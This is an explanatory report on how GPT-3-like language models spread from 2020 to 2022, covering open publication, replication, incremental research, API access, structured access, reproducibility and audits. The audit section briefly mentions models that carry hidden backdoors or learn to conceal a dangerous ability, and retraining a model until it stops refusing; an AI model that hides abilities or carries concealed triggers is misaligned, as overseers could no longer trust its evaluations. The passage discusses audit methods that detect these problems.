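# How GPT-3-like language models spread: incremental research, open publication and the release of weights

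## What is a GPT-3-like model, and how can one spread?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer program that continues and answers text. The American company OpenAI described it in May 2020, but kept the trained model on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet. Other developers had still built about a dozen similar models by September 2022, and outsiders could download at least two of them and run them on their own machines. The models spread by several routes, and what people could do depended on the route. A group that can train such a model from scratch can probably train the next one too, while a group that has downloaded someone else's can run and alter it but may be no closer to making one.

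### Weights, training and use

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this many times produces sentences, which can be an answer or a translation with a suitable input. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) lists summarizing documents, making recommendations, writing software and solving quantitative problems among the tasks that such models now handle.

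The model computes the probabilities in a very long calculation, and the constants in that calculation are called its weights, or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 350 gigabytes. Anyone who has a copy of the file can run the model, change it or copy it again.

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The model predicts each token in the training text from the tokens before it. If p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, training lowers the average of −log p over the text, which is called the loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, in batches that held 3.2 million tokens at full size, so its weights were adjusted roughly 100,000 times. Training compute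 is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly six operations per parameter per token.

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's researchers filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from it down to 570 gigabytes, then added a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. They drew more often on the sources they considered better, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

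Running a trained model leaves its weights fixed, and the cost comes a little at a time, with each word the model generates. Training is a single large expense, and mistakes in it are expensive to undo. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that they tried to remove the test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated how much the overlap had inflated the scores and marked or dropped the doubtful results.

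### What was new about GPT-3

Before GPT-3, the usual way to get good results from a language model was fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller dataset made for one task. This took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and every new task needed a new dataset. Brown and colleagues instead put examples of the task in the model's input, called the prompt, without changing its weights. The prompt usually held 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit, followed by a new case for the model to complete. They call this few-shot learning. With one example it is one-shot, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) groups all three under in-context learning, or prompting.

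GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA when given only an instruction, and 71.2% when the prompt included examples. The best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory had reached 60.5%. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with an earlier record of 68%. It scored lower than fine-tuned models on Natural Questions (29.9% against 36.6%), and did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests. GPT-3 was important because a single set of weights, not adjusted for any of these tasks, came close to specialised systems on many of them and beat a few.

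A user who only needs to write a prompt does not need the weights, so OpenAI could sell the use of GPT-3 for thousands of purposes without releasing them. But the method was mostly old. Brown and colleagues took the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, changed one detail of how it relates tokens, and described the rest as "relatively straightforward scaling up". They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. Competitors who read the paper learned that a bigger model of a familiar kind would work, and could guess roughly how well.

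### Which models count as GPT-3-like

Much of what outsiders know about the two years after GPT-3 appeared comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, finished in December 2022. Cottier wanted to know how more powerful AI systems might one day spread, and chose GPT-3 as a case recent enough to document.

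He defines a GPT-3-like model as a dense neural network trained with at least 10^23 FLOP of compute to predict the next piece of text. A dense network uses all of its parts for every prediction, while a sparse one uses only some of them for each input. The model must also have been trained on enough data to follow, at least approximately, the known scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. GPT-3 itself used about three times the minimum compute.

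A model can have more parameters than GPT-3 but use less training compute. PanGu-α, which Huawei and several Chinese partners built in 2020, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, and Cottier estimated its training compute at around 5 × 10^22 FLOP, too little to meet the definition. He was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3.

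The threshold is still a flawed proxy for what a model can do, as Cottier acknowledges. Developers can waste compute, and even careful ones can get quite different results from the same amount. The AI laboratory DeepMind used as much compute to train Chinchilla as it had for its earlier model Gopher, but Chinchilla, a smaller network trained on more text, did significantly better. Using the formula that DeepMind published alongside Chinchilla, Cottier calculated that about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP should be enough to reach GPT-3's predicted loss, a third of what OpenAI had used. A model just over the threshold might therefore match GPT-3 or be much less capable. Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability, since two models with the same loss can perform differently on particular tasks.

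He uses the threshold anyway for practical reasons. Compute costs money, so developers try not to waste it, and loss falls predictably as compute grows. Compute is also easy to estimate from a model's parameter and token counts, which most developers published at the time, whereas nobody has a fair way to compare the test scores of Chinese and English models. These reasons seem good enough for deciding which models belong in a survey, but they are weak evidence that any given model on the list was as capable as GPT-3.

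### What can spread, and by which routes

Cottier calls the spread of AI technology from one developer or user to others "diffusion". Several things can spread, and some are much more useful to a recipient than others. A recipient can use a model's weights without knowing how to train one. Training code and datasets save work only for developers who have the chips to run a training job. Methods include the settings of a training run, such as the number of layers in the network and the size of each adjustment to the weights. Brown and colleagues published these settings for all eight of their models, along with the proportions of the data mix, but OpenAI did not release the weights.

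The mere knowledge that something works can also spread, and very easily. It may have mattered most for the strongest competitors. Cottier judges that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a GPT-3-like model before May 2020, but had not realised how useful such models would be or how predictable the gains from scaling them up were.

Three routes account for nearly all the cases he found.

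- Open publication means that the authors of a model, dataset or piece of code make it available to others, or agree to its release. In July 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration that the company Hugging Face and French state agencies had set up, put out the weights of its model BLOOM for anyone to download.
- Replication means training a new model from random weights to the same design as an existing one and ending up with nearly the same performance. Cottier set the permitted gap at two percentage points on the tests that both models had taken, and calls that figure somewhat arbitrary. His example is OPT-175B, which the research arm of Meta published in May 2022 as a deliberate copy of GPT-3.
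- Incremental research means making a fairly small change to a known method and so producing a comparable or better model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. It has 178 billion parameters, almost the same as GPT-3, and a different way of cutting text into tokens that gives it a larger vocabulary.

Cottier counts incremental research as a kind of spread because a group able to build a variant could probably have built the original, so these models show who had the ability. This is reasonable, though it is also fair to object that AI21 Labs received nothing from OpenAI beyond a published paper. A count of such models measures how many groups could build one, but not how many people had access to one.

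One route can also lead to another. Meta replicated GPT-3 and then gave approved researchers the weights of the replica, so those researchers got the model through open publication. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so another developer had to build a model of this class before anyone could download one.

Multiple discovery, in which two groups reach the same result independently, could also explain the appearance of GPT-3-like models. If several laboratories were already about to build something like GPT-3, OpenAI's paper made little difference to them. Cottier looked for signs of multiple discovery and concluded that it was not a significant factor.

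The remaining routes don't require the developer's consent. In a leak, someone with legitimate access to a model publishes it without permission. In theft, an intruder copies it from the owner's servers. Cottier's list also includes extortion, in which someone uses threats to obtain the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Cottier classes unauthorised distillation as a form of replication because the copier still has to do some training. It is better treated as a separate route, since the copier needs only a large enough supply of the stronger model's answers, not its original design or data.

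### How far the evidence for 2020 to 2022 reaches

The Rethink Priorities study took roughly 500 hours, most of them between April and August 2022. Cottier examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition. He included the other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B (from the volunteer research group EleutherAI), because they looked like attempts at a GPT-3-like model that had fallen short. In a wider but shallower survey, which ran to 1 September 2022, he found 13 models that met the definition. He also consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models; the rest studied AI governance.

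Few of those experts had built the models in question. Developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM gave Cottier some information, but for the other models he relied mostly on published papers and his own reasoning. Many of his figures therefore have wide ranges. These are subjective 90% confidence intervals, meaning that Cottier thought it 90% likely that the true value lay inside. For the cost of a training run, they typically extend from 0.4 to 2.7 times his central estimate, and some of his other ranges span a factor of ten. Cottier warns in his notes that the database behind the study is incomplete, with most cells empty, and that its sources are not always the most reliable available.

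All nine of Cottier's cases are language models, and other kinds of AI have spread at different speeds. Readers asked him why small companies had matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, so much sooner than anyone matched GPT-3. He pointed to better chips and to the lower compute needed. Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-3. He guessed that if his cases turned out not to generalise at all, the probabilities he gave his broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average.

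Cottier was 80% confident that open publication, replication and incremental research were the most common and most important routes in his cases. But the evidence available to him was also biased toward these routes, because researchers announce their publications and replications, while theft is kept secret and is unlikely to show up in papers or code repositories.

The study also includes little evidence from after September 2022, which affected how it classified OPT-175B. Cottier had counted the model as a successful replication because it trailed GPT-3 by about two points on average across 14 tests, at the limit of what his definition allowed. Commenters objected that it was noticeably worse in use. Cottier replied that he would probably not have classed it as a success if he were starting again, and that he had missed important evidence while the finished draft sat for some months.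 The only other deliberate attempt at a full replication that he knew of was EleutherAI's, which had run short of compute. On his revised view, nobody in his survey had replicated GPT-3, and every model in it that equalled or surpassed GPT-3 came from developers who had set out to build something a little different.

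## What can outsiders do with a model they reach only through an API?

OpenAI did publish the weights of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, but in stages over nine months. In February 2019 it released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and held back the others because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

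While OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, its researchers looked for misuse by watching forums with a history of spreading disinformation (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that the people talking had the skills or plans to do it. This is weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who are much harder to watch, as the researchers acknowledge. Four academic partners got the larger versions early, under a non-commercial legal agreement or through an interface that returned only the model's text. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 themselves, and the Brown group published its copy. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that holding back the largest version would not stop a determined imitator.

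### How OpenAI opened GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an API, or application programming interface, which is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would pay for research, the model was too expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and the company could cut off a harmful use of the API but couldn't recall a published model. The commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, so the choice doesn't show how much each mattered.

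OpenAI first opened the service to a few people in a private trial, which was free for two months and limited to "qualified customers", as VentureBeat reported. Developers then had to pass a review before they could launch an application. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was, since a tool with a narrow purpose is harder to abuse. It suggested limiting the length of inputs and outputs as one safeguard. Tens of thousands applied to a separate programme for academic researchers, but OpenAI admitted very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

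Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, got more than API access. In September 2020 it announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 (Microsoft, 2020). The phrase caused some confusion, because other customers could still send requests through the API. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave Microsoft "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", which it could build into its own products. GeekWire explained that other customers could not get at the code or the technical advances in it.

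By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. In November, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries, saying that better safeguards had made this possible. It still reviewed applications before launch, offered a free content filter, and published a list of forbidden output that included spam, malware, adult content and political campaign material.

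A month later customers could fine-tune GPT-3 through the same pay-as-you-go service. They uploaded a file of examples, and OpenAI trained and ran the custom version on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT-3 for your application* (2021), fewer than 100 examples were enough to see a benefit, and one customer raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%. OpenAI was selling the service and chose which customer to mention, but the result does show that some adaptation is possible without the weights.

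Other developers copied the arrangement. AI21 Labs sold access to Jurassic-1-Jumbo through an API called AI21 Studio, which was open to anyone and had a free tier. It opened in August 2021, three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list, so competition may have been one reason OpenAI loosened its rules. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, also offered its model Yuan 1.0 through an API. Customers whom OpenAI turned away now had other suppliers, but none of them released its weights.

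### One request, from the user to the server and back

Suppose a company runs a homework service that answers only questions about mathematics. A pupil types a question about triangles, and the company's software adds it to the end of a prepared prompt. The prompt contains a few mathematics questions with answers and a politics question with a polite refusal, so that the model will continue the pattern. The software sends the full prompt to the model's owner, along with a secret key that identifies the company's account.

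The owner can intervene before the model processes a prompt. Its server checks the API key and can refuse an account that is suspended or from an unsupported country. It can delay or reject requests that exceed the account's quota, and record each prompt with the account and time. It can also run the prompt through a filter, often a smaller model that classifies text as permitted or forbidden.

If the request passes, the prompt goes to the model. The owner decides which version of the model runs, whether to add hidden instructions before the customer's text, and how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Customers can often adjust some of this, such as the temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less frequent. A second filter can block the finished answer. The server then counts the tokens, bills the company for them and returns the text, which the homework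 service shows to the pupil.

If the homework service later starts sending prompts for political slogans, the owner can notice the change in the records and close the account.

Even a paying customer in good standing cannot do several things that anyone with the weights could do:

- **Inspect the model.** The customer gets words, and sometimes their probabilities, but not the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an answer.
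- **Copy it.** The file never leaves the owner's servers, although a customer can still use the model's answers for distillation.
- **Run it privately.** Every prompt passes through the owner's machines, including any trade secrets or medical records in it.
- **Fine-tune it freely.** The customer can use only the training method that the owner offers, for purposes that the owner allows, and cannot take the result elsewhere.
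- **Keep an old version.** When the owner shuts a version down, nobody outside can run it again.

### The case for structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued that these restrictions are worth having. He noted that a file of weights is both information and a tool. Its holder can read, copy and share it, and can also run it on a suitable computer. An API lets people use the tool without receiving the information. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

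He thinks publishing only part of the information does not work nearly as well, because a recipient knows either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. Its developers at Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot, and the rest had nothing that worked. Publication is also permanent, and the first recipients can hand the files to others. By contrast, an API lets the owner set different rules for different users and change them when a new danger appears.

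Structured access, as Shevlane describes it, needs two kinds of control. Controls on use govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those rules, for instance by retraining it until it no longer refuses a request. He does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, because anyone who downloaded a version could modify it and the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at the risky tasks.

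A model's owner can set rules for people who use it through an API, but once someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model, outsiders can avoid those rules by downloading that one instead. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop where participants suggested that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results.

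The workshop also left open who should get access, and why. With an API, the model's owner decides, and critics object that this concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replies that publishing weights gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. He adds that wide availability doesn't necessarily help the weak, since an employee can hardly use AI surveillance software against an employer. He proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access and require some access for outside researchers. His reply is a good answer to the claim that open weights always spread power, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to the companies, and he concedes that the outside rules still had to be developed.

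### Why results are hard to reproduce

Scientists need to be able to repeat experiments, but a model they reached through an API may no longer be available. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a language model to list every model in 74,029 papers on language processing published from 2018 to 2026, checked a sample by hand, and compared the list with providers' published retirement dates. They found 20,575 papers that had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one version that the provider had deprecated (announced it would retire), and 34.3% relied on at least one that the provider had already shut down.

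The lower figure is the better measure of what science has lost so far, because a deprecated model may still be running. A paper that tested several models may also lose only some of its results. But in 1,348 papers, none of the closed models from these three companies was still available. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers often cannot tell which model to run even when it still exists.

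Models can become unavailable within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names fifteen models, ten of which went out of service between its measurements, which ended on 11 June 2026, and a check on 17 August. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) describes an earlier case. Researchers were halfway through a study of students using Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, when the company announced that it would withdraw the model within a week. After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available until early 2024. The researchers advised others to use open models, but acknowledged that these might perform less well and would require expensive hardware.

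A model can also change while keeping its name. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which OpenAI's June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored as much as 60% higher or lower than the March releases. They add that an outsider cannot tell which part of a service caused a given answer. OpenAI served the original GPT-3 more or less on its own, whereas a later chat service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and stored facts about the user. *Language Models as a Service* (2023) proposes a partial check in which outsiders store the answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with new ones from time to time. The comparison is difficult because many services give varying answers to the same prompt even when the model has not changed.

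Some research needs only an API. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient to show that some system can do a task at all, or to propose solutions that a researcher can then verify independently. Comparisons between models would be reliable in principle if the provider offered fixed versions, kept them available and separated the model from the software around it. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires the weights, and sometimes the training data or code.

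### Why audits stay shallow, and what deeper access would add

An audit of an AI system looks for risks such as bias, leaks of private data or help with weapons. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors miss a lot when they have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors try the ones they think of. They may overlook a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. When the system declines a dangerous request, they also cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

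White-box access, which includes the weights and activations, allows stronger tests. An auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or learned not to show it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about the training data and the developer's own tests, because auditors cannot tell from the weights how the developer made its choices.

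Defenders of structured access can answer that none of this requires publishing the weights. Shevlane had already suggested that researchers could send the developer an analysis program to run and receive only the results. Casper and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. The idea is practical, since researchers already work this way with open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a system that lets researchers write an experiment on their own computers and run it on shared servers that hold the model. The system does not provide access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

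Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders more access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that even a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, as other industries do. That seems plausible for a few professional evaluators, but these measures would be hard to extend to thousands of academics.

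Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also see some internal values and more of the developer's documents. At the highest, they have full access to the internals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are meant to supply a definition. In practice, evaluators' access has often been closer to the lowest level. In 2025, Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

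Some evaluators get more access than ordinary API users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the tests that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carried out on OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, but adds that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that admitting only people in a few priority fields may shut out useful work that nobody foresaw. Vetted access can make particular audits much better, but it doesn't help an ordinary reader who wants to rerun a published experiment.

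### Access to the leading models in late 2026

In 2021 OpenAI was removing barriers for new customers, at least in the countries it supported. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since added some. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that a policy in force from 12 November 2026 bars people and businesses in unsupported regions from using Claude, along with companies elsewhere that owners in those regions control. China is an unsupported region, so a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent could lose access.

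Some users must also prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the requirements as a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and, in some cases, a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, does the checking. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a company spokesperson's statement in June 2026 that the privacy policy's new rules on identity documents concerned a small group of users with flagged accounts, who could use the documents to appeal. Anthropic's help page describes a wider practice, saying that users may also get a request for identification when they try to reach "certain capabilities" or during routine checks.

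Reports are too few and too mixed to show whether Anthropic suspends accounts because of nationality. In October, holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. The company had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Some users with Chinese passports also reported closures, while others kept their accounts.

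Developers reserve some models for people they select. Government institutes and contracted evaluators can test a model before its release. Evaluators may also get a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests, to measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

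## How did other developers build comparable models without GPT-3's weights?

A company that wanted more than API access could train its own model. With enough chips and engineers, it could start from the design and settings in Brown and colleagues' paper and change whatever it liked. Between May 2021 and April 2022, developers in five countries announced nine models that met Cottier's definition of GPT-3-like, and he classes all nine as incremental research.

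Cottier suspects that few developers saw much reason to copy GPT-3 exactly. A different model might beat GPT-3 on its own tests or work in another language, and results that look new get more attention and are easier to publish.

### Nine models and a near miss

The table lists the nine models, along with PanGu-α, in the order their developers made them public. Compute is in units of 10^23 FLOP; GPT-3 used 3.1 of these units. For Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, Chinchilla and PaLM, the compute figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A question mark means the developer published too little to determine the entry.

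| Model | Developer (country) | Made public | Parameters | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Main change from GPT-3 | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (near miss) | Huawei and partners (China) | April 2021 | 207 billion | 0.5 | Chinese text, far less training | Full-size weights not released |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 billion | 0.5 to 7 (?) | Korean text and tokens | Naver's own interface |
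| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 3.2 | Larger vocabulary | API |
| LaMDA-PT | Google (US) | September 2021 | 137 billion | 3.6 | More dialogue in the training text | Weights not released |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA (US) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6 | Three times the size | Weights not released |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 billion | 3.5 | Chinese text | API |
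| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | 260 billion | Near GPT-3's (?) | Chinese text | Weights not released |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.0 to 6.3 | Larger, with more books | DeepMind researchers only |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind (UK) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 5.9 | Smaller network, more text | Weights not released |
| PaLM | Google (US) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 25 | Three times the size | Weights not released |

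HyperCLOVA has the least certain figure. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a version with 204 billion parameters in May 2021, but *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) describes models of up to 82 billion. One public database puts the large version's compute at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP without citing a source. With that much compute, Naver would have trained it on only about 44 billion tokens. Yet Naver trained the 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens for most of the paper's tests, and later on 300 billion.

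Cottier considered a calculation that gave 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the large version was trained on all 560 billion tokens in Naver's collection. He rounded this down to 5 × 10^23 and estimated a 50% chance that the model was at least as capable as GPT-3. The assumed token count looks high, because the 82-billion-parameter model was trained on only about half of the collection. With 300 billion tokens, the large version would have used 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model alone would qualify Naver as a builder, since training it on 300 billion tokens took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above Cottier's threshold.

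### What the builders changed

Kim and colleagues at Naver used the same kind of network as GPT-3 but trained it on Korean, which made up less than 0.02% of the characters in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3's way of splitting text into tokens also suits Korean badly, because it works on bytes and each Korean character takes three. The researchers first ran the text through software that separates word stems from the particles and endings attached to them. They then trained the 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days on 1,024 NVIDIA A100 chips.

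With 70 examples in the prompt, this model correctly judged 88.2% of film reviews as positive or negative. A smaller model fine-tuned on the task scored 89.7%. Few-shot learning therefore worked in another language, but better on some tasks than others. When translating from Korean to English, the model scored 10.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a specialised system scored 40.3. Kim and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little English.

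Jurassic-1-Jumbo's larger vocabulary lets one token cover more text. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Gopher, compared how well Jurassic-1-Jumbo and GPT-3 predicted text from various sources. Jurassic-1-Jumbo did better on most, including scientific papers and online discussions, and slightly worse on philosophy papers and one collection of books. AI21 Labs had reportedly raised only $34.5 million before it announced the model, so the model was a very large project for the company.

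Microsoft and NVIDIA mainly made the network bigger. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how they divided the training text among groups of chips, the layers of the network among the chips in a group, and the arithmetic within a layer among several chips. The model set records on several tests, but it scored 47.9% on a high-school reading exam, hardly more than GPT-3's 46.8%. It is also weak evidence that the ability to build such models had spread, because Microsoft had supplied the computers that trained GPT-3 and held a licence to its code.

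Building a model comparable to GPT-3 took long training as well as a large network, and PanGu-α was not trained for long enough. Cottier considers it about equally likely that its developers ran out of time, ran out of money or hit a technical problem they could not solve. In September 2021 Kim and colleagues still described the training of the full-size model as ongoing, which is consistent with its developers having published before they finished.

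### How DeepMind built Gopher in seven months

DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google's parent company, began scaling up language models months before OpenAI described GPT-3, according to Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper. Irving told Cottier that the work started soon after he joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. His colleagues wanted models that could talk with people about their wishes and help them supervise more capable AI systems. Irving also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

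The dates that Rae and colleagues give are consistent with his account. In November 2020, DeepMind collected the web pages that supplied nearly half of Gopher's training text. It trained the model for 920 hours, about 38 days, in November and December. The programme was older, but the final data collection and the training run came after OpenAI's paper.

Like OpenAI, DeepMind started from the design of GPT-2 when it built its model, Gopher. DeepMind changed how the network rescales values between layers and represents the distance between tokens. Gopher was trained on the same amount of text as GPT-3, but books made up 27% of it, compared with 16% for GPT-3. The weights and the training algorithm's working data filled about 2.5 terabytes, and each processor core had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to split the training across 4,096 chips.

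Even DeepMind's experienced team made a mistake in training Gopher, storing the model's weights at low numerical precision to save memory. The team later found that many adjustments to the weights had been too small to register, so parts of the network had stopped learning. It advised other developers to keep a more precise copy of the weights during training.

The published figures for Gopher's compute differ because people counted different things. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Rae and colleagues report 6.3 × 10^23, which includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, and Cottier uses 5.8 × 10^23. All three are well above GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23.

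Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with earlier language models, including GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and Megatron-Turing NLG, on 124 tasks. Gopher beat the best earlier model on 100 of them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and GPT-3 43.9%. Gopher did worse than GPT-3 on the TriviaQA quiz questions (57.1% against 71.2%), and its 25% in abstract algebra was no better than guessing. Cottier is 90% confident that Gopher was the first language model to outperform GPT-3 overall, which seems right despite these exceptions.

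The seven months run from the publication of OpenAI's paper to the end of Gopher's training. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put about 14 months between the ends of the two training runs. Outsiders learned of Gopher only in December 2021, when DeepMind published its paper.

### Why Google took longer

Google had enough computing power to train a comparable model before GPT-3 appeared. By January 2020 it had spent about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, on Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to build a GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether they would have made it a priority.

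Google described LaMDA-PT, its first dense model on this scale, in September 2021. LaMDA-PT was probably weaker than GPT-3, but PaLM, which followed in April 2022, was clearly better. Cottier estimates that Google produced PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper and published it some months later. He attributes the delay mainly to a belief within Google that scaling up language models was not very interesting.

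Google was also scaling up sparse networks, which Cottier's definition leaves out. Rae and colleagues mention two, the Switch Transformer and GLaM. The Switch Transformer had more than a trillion parameters but took less compute to train than Gopher. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters and did better than GPT-3 across 29 language tasks, with a third of GPT-3's training compute. Google had described GLaM by December 2021, several months before PaLM, so it caught up with GPT-3 sooner than a count of dense models suggests.

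### Did the leading laboratories lack insight or resources?

Cottier seems to be right that Google and DeepMind already had the means to build a GPT-3-like model in May 2020. Meena shows that Google could afford a training run of roughly this size, and DeepMind finished a larger one within months. But he thinks DeepMind paid less attention to scaling than OpenAI did, and Google paid the least. In his view, DeepMind was already noticing the full significance of scaling when GPT-3 appeared, and its researchers may have seen the benefits about as clearly as OpenAI's did.

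Part of the insight was already public. Rae and colleagues note that two groups had independently found that a language model's loss falls along a predictable curve as the model grows. OpenAI published its version in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. But the curve didn't directly show how useful a larger model would be, and nobody could be sure from it that such a model would learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt until GPT-3 demonstrated it.

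Cottier's informants disagreed about how surprising GPT-3 was. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory said that several groups were building bigger ones every few months, but not everyone thought scale mattered most. Turc didn't think GPT-3 had surprised specialists, and considered it impressive mainly as engineering. Cottier attributes GPT-3's early arrival to OpenAI's willingness to pay for the compute and solve the engineering problems.

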